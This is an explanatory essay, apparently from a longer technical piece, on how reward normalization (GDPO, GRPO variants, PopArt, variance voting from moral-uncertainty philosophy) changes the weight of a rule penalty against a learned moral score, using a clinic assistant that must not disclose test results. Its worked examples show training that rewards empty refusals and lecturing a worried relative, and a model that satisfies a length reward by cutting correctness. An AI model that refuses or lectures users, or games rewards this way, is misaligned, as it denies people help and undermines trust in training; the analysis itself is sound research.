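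Their explanation is that short answers are easier to write than correct ones, so the model learns to be brief first. In a smaller model, the length reward nearly reached its maximum within about 100 of the 500 training steps, while correctness temporarily fell. Once every response in a group is short enough, they all get the same length reward, so its weight has no effect. A rule that the clinic's assistant can satisfy by refusing every request could behave the same way.

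Conditioning one reward on the other worked better. The model got the point for length only if its answer was also correct.

| Training on AIME problems | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate rewards | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, conditioned length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, separate rewards | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, conditioned length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

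With separate rewards, both methods made the model less accurate than before training. GDPO with the conditioned reward was the only combination that improved accuracy, but it also produced more long answers. Lowering the weight on the conditioned reward also steadily increased the share of long answers, so the weight could now be used to control that share.

In the clinic example, the closest equivalent would give credit for following the rule only when a response's moral score is high enough. Suppose the credit is 2 points and the threshold is zero. Helping without disclosing then totals 2.9, while refusing and lecturing stay at −0.4 and −1.1, so the assistant can't earn credit through empty refusals. However, disclosing stays at 1.8, well above refusing, so training could encourage disclosure if the assistant rarely finds the helpful answer.

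The designer could instead count the moral score only when a response complies. *GDPO* replaces a reward with zero when its condition fails, which works for rewards of 0 or 1. But a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero, so if disclosure got zero, it would still beat refusing, which scores −0.4. The replacement value has to be lower than any score a compliant response could get, so that no moral score can offset a violation.

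*What Broke & Why* also recommends this kind of gating. It reports that GDPO failed in practice, and instead rewards good working habits only to the extent that the answer is correct. Its evidence comes from one practitioner's runs on small hardware, where the rewards came from programs that check answers, not from learned judgments.

### Objections to adding z-scores

Several papers from 2026 accept that each reward needs its own normalization but object to simply adding the results. *GD²PO* (2026) argues that opposing signals cancel out and proposes dropping responses whose rewards conflict. Its strictest form keeps a response only if all its z-scores have the same sign. In the clinic example, disclosure has a positive moral score and a negative rule score, while refusing and lecturing have the reverse. The strict filter would drop all three and leave only the helpful draft, so training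 would no longer directly discourage disclosure.

Conflicting rewards can cancel out, as they nearly did in an experiment with MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues used it to train a Qwen model on two rewards, one from a reward model that favors long answers and one for matching a reference length. The first score went from 5.55 to 5.51 and the second from 0.42 to 0.44. With GRPO, the first rose to 5.81 and the second fell to 0.36. Ichihara and colleagues consider staying near the starting point the right outcome when both rewards matter, but they warn that equal weights can be a problem when one objective has priority over another, such as safety over style.

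*Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) focuses on cases where a secondary reward reverses the sign set by the main one. If the rule is the main concern and half the responses in a group break it, each violation has a z-scored penalty of −1, so a violation whose moral score is more than one standard deviation above the mean gets a positive advantage. If three-quarters of the responses break the rule, 0.58 standard deviations is enough. Training can therefore encourage some violations when they are most common, although the rare compliant responses get a larger boost.

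*Make Sparse Rewards Count* points out that per-reward normalization balances rewards within groups but not across them, because some rewards vary in fewer groups than others. As a policy's violation rate falls from 5% to 1%, the share of its groups of eight that contain both violating and compliant responses falls from about a third to 8%. The moral score usually varies in every group, so it supplies a growing share of the total training signal. The paper's method weights rewards to correct this imbalance, which for a rule would mean a heavier penalty as violations become rarer.

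*Safety as a Budget* (2026) trains models that handle images and text, and subtracts a penalty based on the estimated probability that a response is harmful. The penalty's multiplier adjusts to keep the harm rate within a set budget. The method does not divide the advantages by their standard deviation, so that a larger multiplier produces a stronger push against harm. It also calibrates the harm estimates, because a biased estimate could switch the penalty off or drive the multiplier to its maximum.

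## What does PopArt-style rescaling fix, and what does it leave open?

Z-scoring within a group requires several responses to the same prompt. Many reinforcement learning methods instead get their baseline from a value network, a neural network that predicts how much reward the policy will collect from a given situation onward. An action's advantage is then the reward that followed minus the network's prediction. Value networks learn poorly when rewards are very large, very small or changing in size. PopArt, which van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), deals with this by continually rescaling the numbers the network has to predict.

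PopArt's effect on a blended objective depends on what the value network predicts. If one output predicts the total, S − cV, PopArt makes learning easier and leaves the exchange rate between the moral score and the penalty at c. If separate outputs predict the moral score and the penalty, and the trainer adds their normalized advantages, the exchange rate changes during training. PopArt doesn't apply directly to GRPO, which has no value network.

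### How one update works

The last layer of a value network multiplies a list of features, h, by weights, W, and adds a constant, b. When the targets (the numbers the network learns to predict) double in size, the updates to this layer also double, which is appropriate. But van Hasselt and colleagues show that the updates to all earlier layers quadruple. A step size that works at one scale can therefore be far too large or too small at another.

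With PopArt, the last layer's output is in standard deviations, and a formula converts it back to reward units:

prediction = σ(Wh + b) + μ

For each new target Y, the trainer does four things:

1. It updates a running mean of the targets, μ′ = (1 − β)μ + βY, and a running mean of their squares, ν′ = (1 − β)ν + βY². The number β sets how quickly old targets fade from the averages.
2. It computes the new standard deviation, σ′ = √(ν′ − μ′²).
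3. It adjusts the last layer to compensate: W′ = (σ/σ′)W and b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′.
4. It trains the network toward the normalized target, (Y − μ′)/σ′.

Suppose the running mean is 1, the standard deviation is 2, and β is 0.1, which is much larger than usual but makes the arithmetic easier to follow. The network has one feature, h = 1.5, with W = 0.4 and b = −0.1. Its output is 0.5, so its prediction is 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 2. The next target is 10.

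The mean rises to 1.9 and the mean of the squares rises from 5 to 14.5, so the new standard deviation is √(14.5 − 3.61) = 3.3. The compensating step changes W to 0.242 and b to −0.333. The output is now 0.03, and the prediction is 3.3 × 0.03 + 1.9, which is still 2. Without the compensating step, the prediction would have jumped to 3.55 before the network had learned anything, and its predictions for every other situation would also have shifted.

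The normalized target is (10 − 1.9)/3.3 = 2.45. Under the old statistics it would have been 4.5, so updating the statistics first makes the training step gentler. This order also gives a guarantee, because a normalized target can never be further from zero than

√((1 − β)/β)

The bound on the normalized target is 3 for β = 0.1 and about 100 for β = 0.0001, whatever the rewards are, because an extreme target also enlarges the standard deviation that divides it. For β = 1/4, the bound is √3, which is also the largest possible z-score in a group of four.

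An experiment with a small network shows why the compensating step matters. The network learned to convert binary codes into numbers from 0 to 1,023, but every thousandth example had a target of 65,535. Ordinary training needed a small step size to remain stable when these large targets appeared, so it learned slowly. Rescaling without compensation learned faster, but its errors on the ordinary numbers rose after each large target. PopArt, which includes the compensating step, did much better than either method.

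Van Hasselt and colleagues also prove that, for plain gradient descent on squared error, PopArt gives the same predictions as leaving the targets alone and dividing the updates to the earlier layers by σ². So PopArt changes how the network learns but not the quantity it predicts.

### Reward clipping and the Atari experiments

Before PopArt, researchers usually handled different reward sizes in Atari games with reward clipping, which replaces rewards above 1 with 1 and rewards below −1 with −1. This stabilizes training but changes the goal. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points, but after clipping it is worth no more than a pellet. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) give a similar example in *Observe and Look Further*: in Bowling, clipping makes knocking down one pin as good as knocking down ten.

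Clipping would also limit the penalty in a blended objective. If the clinic's developers clipped each total to between −1 and 1, disclosing the test result would get −1 for any penalty of 2.8 or more. Lecturing the relative, which has a total of −1.1, would also get −1, so training would no longer penalize a serious violation more than an unpleasant but permitted answer.

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained agents on 57 Atari games with clipped rewards, with the original rewards, and with the original rewards plus PopArt. They recorded the typical size of the gradient (the quantity that determines each training update) in each game. With PopArt, the sizes for 95% of the games spanned less than two orders of magnitude, from roughly 1 to 20. They spanned almost four orders of magnitude with clipping and more than six with the original rewards alone, so no single step size could have suited all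 the games.

Restoring the true rewards with PopArt made agents pursue the intended trade-off, but it didn't always make them better at the game. PopArt agents did at least as well as agents trained on clipped rewards on 32 of the 57 games. In Ms. Pac-Man, the PopArt agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher, but performance fell substantially on some games, such as Video Pinball. In Time Pilot, the PopArt agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly for a large reward, while the clipped agent shot at everything that moved and ended up with more points. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute such results partly to short planning horizons, since both agents gave little weight to rewards more than about a dozen seconds away.

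### One network for 57 games

Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, trained a single agent on all 57 Atari games at once. Each game had its own output, or head, in the value network, with its own mean and standard deviation. These differed widely between games. For example, the running mean exceeded 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never rose above 15 in Bowling.

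They also extended PopArt to the policy. In the 2016 experiments, the agent had no separate policy and mostly picked the action with the highest predicted value. Here the policy was a separate part of the network, and it learned from each game's advantages divided by that game's standard deviation. The table gives scores relative to human players, who are at 100%. The Atari scores are medians, and the last row is an average with each task's score capped at 100%.

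| Tasks | Without PopArt | With PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games, clipped rewards | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| 57 Atari games, original rewards | 0.3% | 107.0% |
| 30 tasks in a 3D environment | 58.4% | 72.8% |

(The paper's text gives 101% for the second row.) An agent with a separate head for each game but no rescaling did slightly worse than the original agent, so the improvement came from the rescaling, not the extra heads.

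PopArt gave every game a similar influence on training, however many points it awarded. This suits a collection of games because the agent plays one at a time and never has to give up points in Bowling to gain points in Crazy Climber. In a blended objective, the rule penalty and the moral score apply to the same response, and giving them similar influence overrides the designer's choice of how much moral score should offset a given penalty.

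### Where PopArt did less well

Pohlen and colleagues used their own method for handling large rewards in Ape-X DQfD, an agent that learned partly from recordings of an expert player. When they replaced that method with PopArt, the agent still learned some games, but its overall performance was significantly worse. They suggest that the recordings may have exposed the network to very high rewards before PopArt's statistics had adapted.

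If PopArt's step size β is 0.0001 and its statistics start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a first target of 1,000 is normalized to 99.5. That is within the bound of about 100 and much smaller than 1,000, but still far larger than the values near 1 that PopArt aims for.

Their own method compresses predicted values with a function close to a square root. They prove that this preserves the best policy in settings with no randomness. With randomness it may not, because averaging compressed values gives a different result from compressing their average. In the clinic example with c = 100, helping without disclosing scores higher than refusing on raw totals only if the chance of a violation flag is below 1.3%. With compressed values, the limit is about 5.5%. A method meant only to stabilize learning can therefore make an agent more tolerant of rare, heavy penalties.

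In *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) multiplied all the rewards in Catch, a small game, by 0.001, 1 or 1,000. Luo compared A2C, a standard method, with and without PopArt, over 12 runs per setting. A score of 0 means random play and 1 means perfect play.

| Reward multiplier | A2C | A2C with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

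In Luo's experiment, PopArt restored learning when rewards were a thousand times too large but not when they were a thousand times too small. One possible reason, which the experiment doesn't test, is that a running standard deviation grows much faster than it shrinks. A single large target raises it at once, but if it starts at 1 and rewards are tiny, it has to decay gradually. At the rate Hessel and colleagues used, β = 0.0003, it would still be about 0.74 after 2,000 updates. PopArt may be slow to correct the scale of a scorer whose outputs are very small.

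Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, proposed a simpler alternative. It divides the value network's prediction errors by a number based on all the rewards and returns the agent has ever seen, where a return is the discounted total of later rewards:

σ² = Var(R) + Var(γ) × average of G²

R is the reward at one step, G is the return, and γ is the discount factor, which varies because it drops to zero at the end of an episode. The method does not adjust the last layer, because the network keeps predicting in the original units.

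Tests of the rescaling covered 57 Atari games, with one training run per game. With one value head, rescaling made no meaningful difference, probably because the optimizer, Adam, already compensates for much of the effect of scale and developers had tuned the original agent on these games. With ten heads, which predicted clipped and unclipped rewards over five time horizons, rescaling improved performance greatly. Without it, the ten-head agent did little better than the one-head agent. Differences in scale do the most damage when several targets compete to shape one shared network.

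In the ten-head test, PopArt came close to return-based scaling on some measures but had a much lower median score. It was unstable in Asterix, where the score counter resets to zero at one million, giving the agent a sudden reward of −1,000,000. PopArt's statistics jumped after each reset, and the agent's performance repeatedly collapsed. Return-based scaling computes its statistics over the whole of training, so they barely moved.

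### One head for the total

Suppose the clinic's developers train a value network with one head to predict the total, S − cV. PopArt then keeps one mean and one standard deviation, σ, for that total. A response's normalized advantage is its total minus the predicted total, divided by σ. As in standard GRPO, every response has the same divisor, so the exchange rate stays at c.

So one-head PopArt also can't correct a bad exchange rate. If a new scorer triples every moral score and c stays at 2, disclosure has the highest total, and dividing all the totals by the same number doesn't change that. With PopArt, the network would learn the new totals smoothly, and a developer who watched only the training curves might not notice the problem.

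A single PopArt head helps with the arbitrary zero point of a Bradley–Terry score. If typical scores are far from zero, an ordinary value network spends part of its training learning that offset. Schaul and colleagues describe an extreme case in the game Skiing, which gives large negative rewards at every step. The network's average prediction took 500 million frames of play to become accurate, and starting it at a sensible value sped up learning. PopArt's running mean absorbs such offsets, but they remain part of the reward and can still push the agent toward longer or shorter episodes.

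A rare, heavy penalty can slow down learning about everything else. Suppose the totals have a standard deviation of 1, β is 0.0003, and the policy incurs a single penalty of 100. The running standard deviation rises to about 2, which at first halves later advantages, so differences between better and worse compliant answers have half their usual effect on the policy. This fades as the violation drops out of the averages, but its contribution to the running variance takes about 2,300 updates to fall by half.

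Rescaling can also change how far the policy moves from its starting point. If the trainer subtracts the Kullback–Leibler term inside the reward, PopArt divides it by σ with the rest of the reward. If the term is a separate part of the training objective, PopArt divides only the blended objective, and the effective temperature is τσ instead of τ. The policy whose only options were to disclose or to help without disclosing ended at a 25% disclosure rate with c = 2 and τ = 1. With a separate Kullback–Leibler term, it would end at 43% if σ were 4 and at 10% if σ were 0.5.

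### Separate heads for the rule and the score

Developers may prefer separate heads, since these allow them to see which term a prediction comes from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this as the usual arrangement in safe reinforcement learning, where one value network predicts rewards and another predicts costs such as safety violations. If each head has its own PopArt statistics and the trainer adds the normalized advantages, a violation offsets

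c × σ_S/σ_P

points of moral score, where σ_S and σ_P are the running standard deviations of the moral score and the penalty term. For a rule that a response can break once, c cancels, as it does when z-scoring each term in a group. Here, though, the exchange rate depends on the violation rate across recent training, not within one group.

As violations fall from 50% to 1%, the penalty's standard deviation falls about fivefold, so each remaining violation affects the policy about five times as strongly. With c = 2 and σ_S = 1, the exchange rate rises from 2 points to 10 once the running statistics have caught up. The initial rate of 2 happens to equal the designer's penalty, so a developer who checked the rate early in training might conclude that PopArt had preserved that penalty.

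The clinic's four drafts show what this does to training. Suppose the value network correctly predicts the averages for this prompt, 0.3 for the moral score and −0.5 for the penalty term. The drafts are the same in every column below, and only the violation rate in recent conversations differs. In the one-head columns, the moral score and the penalty are uncorrelated across those conversations.

| Response | One head, 50% violations | One head, 1% violations | Two heads, 50% violations | Two heads, 1% violations |
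|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the result | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −6.04 |
| Help without disclosing | 0.78 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 3.11 |
| Refuse | −0.14 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 1.81 |
| Lecture the relative | −0.64 | −0.88 | −0.90 | 1.11 |

With one head, the advantages change in size but keep their signs and proportions. With two heads, disclosure goes from neutral to heavily discouraged, while refusing and lecturing go from discouraged to encouraged, even though the rule, the scorer and c are unchanged. The assistant now learns to lecture a worried relative because other conversations have recently had few violations.

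PopArt's "Preserving Outputs Precisely" step doesn't prevent this, because the outputs it preserves are the value network's predictions in reward units. In the example, the predicted penalty for this prompt is −0.5 both before and after the statistics change. But the policy learns from the advantage divided by σ_P, and for disclosure, the penalty part of that advantage goes from −1.5 to −7.5. In the original 2016 agents, preserving the predictions also preserved the agent's preferences, because the agent chose actions by comparing those predictions directly. This guarantee doesn't extend to a policy that learns from a sum of separately normalized advantages.

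The trainer can use separate heads and still keep the exchange rate. Each head learns from its own normalized targets. The trainer then converts both predictions back to reward units, adds the two advantages, and divides the sum by a single number. This works because the compensating update keeps the predictions in reward units reliable while the statistics change. The result has the same trade-off as using one head.

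Unlike within-group z-scores, PopArt's running statistics cover many prompts, so σ_S includes the differences in moral score between serious conversations and trivial ones. If scores have a standard deviation of 4 across all conversations but only 0.5 between responses to the same prompt, a violation rate of 50% gives an exchange rate of 8 points. That is 16 times the standard deviation among the responses the policy has to choose between, so the rule becomes close to absolute.

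### What published systems do

We know of no published system that applies PopArt to a rule penalty and a learned moral score, though one may exist. The closest known case is *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses PopArt to normalize the predictions of separate reward and cost heads. Its agents learn from observed rewards and costs rather than a learned moral score.

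*Curiosity-Driven Multi-Criteria Hindsight Experience Replay* (2019) is a clear example of adding normalized values. One value network predicts the task reward, and another predicts an exploration bonus. The size of the bonus changes drastically during training, so the method uses PopArt to put both predictions on one scale and then weights them equally. The bonus is a temporary aid with no correct value in task points, so little is lost if rescaling changes how many task points it is worth. More is lost when the rescaled term is a penalty, because a designer set its size to represent the seriousness of a violation.

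Like the method in *Safety as a Budget*, some safe reinforcement learning systems adjust the penalty's multiplier to keep cost within a limit. Scale still affects how they learn. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) reports that when rewards were scaled up or down, the controller's settings had to change in proportion to keep learning the same. Balancing the sizes of the reward and cost gradients made learning roughly the same at every reward scale without changing the settings. The exchange rate between reward and cost is expected to change in such a system, because the designer specifies the limit rather than the rate.

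### When violations vanish and return

With separate heads, PopArt needs a floor on σ_P, the penalty's standard deviation. If the policy stops breaking the rule, σ_P shrinks toward zero, and dividing by it would eventually fail. Van Hasselt and colleagues mention a lower bound on the variance as a precaution against numerical errors. Hessel and colleagues kept σ between 0.0001 and 1,000,000 for the same reason. In a blended objective, the floor also determines how severely training penalizes the first violation after a long period without any.

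Suppose the violation rate has been 1% and then drops to zero. With c = 2 and β = 0.0003, σ_P reaches 0.0001 after about 51,000 updates. If a violation then occurs, its effect depends on the floor and on whether the algorithm updates the statistics before or after it trains on the new target. The original algorithm updates them before. Hessel and colleagues updated them after, which they found worked well enough in their games. The table shows how many points of moral score would offset the first new violation, with σ_S = 1.

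| Floor on σ_P | Training first | Updating statistics first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20,000 | 58 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 58 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 20 |

Updating the statistics before training limits the effect, because the new violation immediately raises σ_P to about 0.035. If training comes first, it uses the old σ_P, and the bound on normalized targets no longer applies. Many trainers cap the total size of an update, which would keep the largest of these values from ruining the policy. But the violation would then account for nearly all of the update, and the moral scores of the other responses in the batch would have little effect.

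A very small σ_P can cause problems even when a response breaks no rule. If the penalty head wrongly predicts a total of −0.01 for a harmless response and σ_P is 0.001, the response gets a normalized advantage of 10 from the rule alone. Schaul and colleagues warn about a similar effect, which they call noise amplification, in methods that divide by the size of recent prediction errors. As predictions improve, these methods keep enlarging the remaining error. Their own method keeps the divisor from falling below the noise in an untrained value network's predictions, typically about 0.01. It also uses the larger of the long-run scale and the current batch's scale, so that a sudden large reward affects the divisor before it affects the network.

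While σ_P is at its floor, c no longer cancels, and doubling the penalty doubles the effect of each violation. The floor therefore gives the designer some control over the exchange rate, which can't exceed c × σ_S divided by the floor. With c = 2 and σ_S = 1, a floor of 0.1 caps the rate at 20 points and takes effect once violations fall below about 0.25% of responses. A floor of 0.5 caps it at 4 points and takes effect below about 7%. At a floor of 1, the largest value σ_P can reach when c = 2, the penalty's scale stops adapting, and the exchange rate changes only with the spread of the moral scores.

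## Is equal variance a fair way to weigh a rule against a score?

Z-scoring each term and running PopArt with separate heads both give the rule penalty and the moral score roughly the same variance. Engineers do this so that one term doesn't dominate the other. Some philosophers who study moral uncertainty, or how to act when you aren't sure which ethical theory is right, have argued that equal variance is also fair.

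Such a person might have 60% credence (degree of belief) in utilitarianism, which judges acts by the well-being they produce, and 40% in a theory that forbids lying even when a lie would help. One natural plan is to score each option under each theory, multiply each score by the credence in that theory, and add the results. Philosophers call a theory's score for an option its choice-worthiness. The sum resembles a blended objective and has the same problem with units.

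### The argument for an equal say

The case for equal variance appears in MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, and in a later paper by MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*. The thesis takes its proofs from a 2013 manuscript by Cotton-Barratt. The argument has five steps:

1. A theory's scores have no natural unit. Multiplying them all by 10 leaves every verdict of the theory unchanged.
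2. Some theories share no unit with each other either, so nothing settles how a point on one scale compares with a point on the other.
3. Two theories with equal credence should have equal influence on the decision.
4. A theory's influence is how far its scores lie from indifference, or how much a little extra credence in it would improve decisions by its own standard.
5. Measured either way, two theories have equal influence only if their scores have equal variance.

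The third step matters because any other choice of scale favors one theory over another. MacAskill and colleagues compare total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being, with average utilitarianism. If the two theories are scaled to agree about worlds with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism outweighs average utilitarianism on nearly every real question about population, because the world has billions of people. Scaling them to agree about unimaginably large populations has the opposite effect.

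The fifth step interprets the first measure geometrically. A theory's scores for n options are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. Theories that score all options the same lie on a straight line and have no influence on any choice. The distance from a point to that line is the square root of the summed squared deviations from the mean, which is √n times the standard deviation. The paper leaves out the √n, which is harmless because every theory scores the same n options. For the moral scores of the clinic's four drafts, the distance is 2.25, twice the standard deviation of about 1.12.

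On the second measure, suppose a theory scores option A higher than option B by d, and a person who might favor either option becomes slightly more confident in the theory. The chance that this changes their decision to A is proportional to d. If it does, the improvement is d on the theory's own scale. The expected improvement is therefore proportional to d², and the average of d² over all pairs of options is proportional to the variance of the theory's scores.

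Each derivation depends on a choice that could have been made differently. The first supports equalizing the average distance from the median if distance means the sum of the absolute differences, or equalizing the range if it means the largest single difference. The second supports equalizing the average absolute difference between options if only the chance of tipping the decision matters, and not the size of the gain. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer variance because it is the only candidate that both arguments can support. A collaborator was less satisfied, and reported in the online post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that their joint search had found no clear winner.

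### The variance of which options?

A normalization can be narrow, using only the options in the current decision, or broad, using all the decisions the person might face. Z-scoring within a group is narrow. MacAskill leaned toward the broad version but admitted that the narrow one is easier to use, since nobody can list every possible option. The 2020 paper favors the broad version more firmly, because narrow normalization ignores that a decision may matter a great deal according to one theory and hardly at all according to another. Narrow normalization can also produce cyclic recommendations, favoring A over B, B over C, and C over A.

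A blend with two rules can also produce a cycle of preferences. Suppose the z-scored moral score has a weight of 0.4 and each z-scored rule a weight of 0.3. Of three drafts, the first keeps both rules, the second breaks one rule and has a higher moral score, and the third breaks both and has the highest. When a group has only two drafts, z-scoring removes the size of the difference on each term, so the term's full weight goes to whichever draft does better on it. The second draft beats the first by 0.4 to 0.3, the third beats the second by the same margin, and the first beats the third by 0.6 to 0.4.

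Broad normalization needs a probability for each decision, and MacAskill and colleagues want those probabilities fixed in advance. If the probabilities followed the person's current beliefs, the exchange rate between theories would shift with each new decision. PopArt's running statistics shift in the same way. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance normalization, like other methods that avoid comparing theories directly, can prescribe a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory the person has any credence in.

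### Variance voting in agents that act step by step

The philosophers had in mind someone choosing between whole outcomes. A reinforcement learning agent takes small actions whose results arrive later. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, adapted the method to that setting. For each theory they estimate Q, the total choice-worthiness to expect after an action. They compute the variance of Q across the actions available in a state, then average that variance over the states the agent visits. The square root of the average is the theory's σ, and the agent takes the action with the highest value of

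sum over theories of credence × (Q − mean Q in this state) / σ

Q has to be calculated on the assumption that the agent will keep following the compromise between theories. In one test, an agent could push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save others, but only after lying to a guard. When each theory's Q was calculated as if the agent would later follow that theory alone, the agent often told the lie and then didn't push. That satisfied neither theory, because the agent had lied and saved nobody.

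Ecoffet and Lehman also tried Nash voting, in which a separate learner represents each theory. Each learner has the same budget to vote for or against actions, and credence scales its votes. Nash voting reduces to variance voting if each vote uses budget equal to its square, the sequence of states is fixed, and a learner may only submit its theory's true Q values, shifted and divided by a constant. Subtracting the mean then uses the least budget, and the smallest divisor the budget allows is proportional to σ. Under these restrictions, giving the learners equal budgets amounts to giving the theories equal variances.

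They tested both methods on small grid versions of the trolley problem. In the basic case, a trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it toward one bystander. Utilitarianism counts everyone who is hit, while a simple form of deontology (which judges acts by rules) counts only people the agent harms by acting. Under Nash voting, the theory with more credence won regardless of X, because each learner used its whole voting budget. Under variance voting, the agent diverted the trolley more readily as X grew. This depends on averaging the variance over episodes with different values of X. With only two options, normalizing separately for each value of X would have removed the differences between them.

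A second case added a middle option that both utilitarianism and deontology rated nearly as high as each theory's top option. Variance voting chose the middle option when the credences in the two theories were close, whereas Nash voting chose one of the extreme options.

The third case added a "doomsday" action, which scored −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. It was never the best option under either theory, and the agent never took it, but adding it changed many decisions from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The effect is large even in a simplified calculation that treats each episode as one decision, with X drawn evenly from 1 to 10. At X = 10 and without doomsday, the agent diverts the trolley once credence in utilitarianism passes about 37%. With doomsday available, the threshold is about 78%, because the −300 increases the σ that divides every utilitarian score.

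These experiments show how the arithmetic behaves but don't test whether anyone would find the compromises fair. Ecoffet and Lehman wrote the scores by hand, ran each variant once, and reported the results as plots. They also constructed a case in which σ never converges. Choosing the first of two actions leads to states where the theories' variances are 1,252 and 1,300, so the choice switches to the second action. That action leads to mirror-image states, so the choice switches back.

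### A draft nobody would send

The doomsday effect can occur without extreme numbers. Suppose the clinic's assistant writes three replies to the relative: one that discloses the result kindly, one that discloses it bluntly, and one that helps without disclosing it. It then adds the familiar lecture as a fourth. The last two columns add the z-scored moral score and the z-scored penalty with equal weights.

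| Response | Moral score S | Violation V | Sum with three drafts | Sum with four drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose kindly | 1.8 | 1 | 0.56 | −0.02 |
| Disclose bluntly | 1.3 | 1 | −0.80 | −0.48 |
| Help without disclosing | 0.9 | 0 | 0.24 | 1.16 |
| Lecture the relative | −1.1 | 0 | (absent) | −0.66 |

Helping wins among the four drafts, but removing the lecture makes kind disclosure win, even though the lecture has a worse moral score than helping and does no better on the rule. In training, the same switch happens without anyone removing the lecture, because the assistant learns to stop lecturing.

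Dropping hopeless drafts before computing the variances is not a reliable remedy. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that it stops working once a third theory with even a little credence favors the option in question. In the clinic example, it fails even without a third theory. The lecture and the blunt disclosure are both dominated, meaning that another draft is at least as good on each term and better on one. Removing them leaves only kind disclosure and helping, which tie exactly.

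Economists call the missing property independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow's theorem shows that a deterministic voting system can't both have this property and always respect unanimous preferences, unless one voter is a dictator. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore doubt that the problem can be fully fixed. S − cV has both properties because whoever set c has already decided how the two units compare, so each draft's total doesn't depend on what else is in the group.

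A defender can answer that dependence on other options is normal when claims compete. MacAskill gives an example from first-order ethics. Someone might hold that curing many broken arms beats curing one person of AIDS, and that curing a vast number of headaches beats curing the broken arms, but not curing the person with AIDS. Whether the headaches count then depends on whether the AIDS patient could be cured instead. That view is coherent, but only because the third option adds a new claim. The option of lecturing the relative adds no such claim, since it has no bearing on whether the patient's result should stay private.

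### Rare rules, absolute rules and shared values

Equal variance gives a rule more weight the less often it comes up. Suppose that in a fraction f of conversations, half the possible replies break a rule, and in the rest, none do. With Ecoffet and Lehman's averaging, the gap between keeping and breaking the rule is 2/√f standard deviations. If disclosure comes up in 1 conversation in 100, the gap is 20. If the clinic also has a rule against calling patients by nicknames, and it comes up in 1 conversation in 10,000, the gap is 200, so this trivial rule gets ten times the weight of the disclosure rule because it comes up less often.

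Equal variance is defensible for rival moral theories. A theory that ranks the options equally in almost every decision has little influence on those decisions, so it can reasonably have more influence on the one where it favors an option. But a rule shouldn't get extra weight just because it rarely applies. The designer could correct the imbalance with weights, but would first have to decide how the two rules compare, which is the judgment that normalization was meant to avoid.

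A rule meant to be absolute has no finite scale to normalize, but z-scoring gives it one. Dividing the penalty by its standard deviation cancels the penalty size c, so a few standard deviations of moral score can sometimes offset the penalty for breaking the rule, however large c is.

MacAskill and colleagues think equal variance is right to limit the influence of such rules. They imagine someone who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and 0.0001% sure of a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. Without normalization, that 0.0001% would rule out lying to save billions of people. A clinic that bans disclosure outright is in a different position, because it has adopted the rule and isn't hedging against a small chance that the rule is right. The clinic should take the rule out of the sum and reject any draft that breaks it before comparing the others.

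The third step of the argument is the hardest to apply here. Equal influence makes sense between theories that are each meant to be a complete account of morality. But the clinic's designers may believe that both privacy and kindness matter, and have some idea of how much kindness would justify a breach of privacy. The penalty and the score are then parts of one moral view, so they need not have equal influence.

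Proponents of equal variance don't apply it between theories that are already comparable. MacAskill's thesis normalizes such theories together, on their shared scale, and Ecoffet and Lehman recommend adding them directly, before any voting begins. The argument for equal variance therefore applies only if the designers think that the rule and the score can't be compared. MacAskill and colleagues do suggest, "more speculatively", that equal variance could also balance incommensurable goods such as welfare and the environment. They also report the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and say that they disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how the theories really compare.

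### Equal ranges and agreed cases

In 2000, Ted Lockhart proposed an older method that treats every theory's best option as equally good and its worst as equally bad. MacAskill reports that critics called the choice of best and worst arbitrary. His own objection is that the method favors theories that sort all options into just two categories. Suppose Sophie is 99% sure of a utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy ones, and 1% sure that lying is absolutely wrong. Lockhart's method makes a lie as bad under the second theory as moving from the top of that scale to the bottom is under the first, so she may not lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family. The online essay *comparing utilities* similarly objects that the method rewards black-and-white preferences.

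A rule penalty is binary. If the penalty and the moral score each have a range of 1 within a group, breaking the rule subtracts a full point, and moral scores differ by at most one point. A draft that breaks the rule can therefore tie with one that keeps it but never beat it. The next table shows how many points of moral score offset a violation in three sets of drafts. Kind disclosure leads helping by 0.9 points in each set.

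| Drafts in the group | Equal variance | Equal range | Fixed c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose kindly, help | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Also disclose bluntly | 0.78 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Also lecture | 2.20 | 2.90 | 2 |

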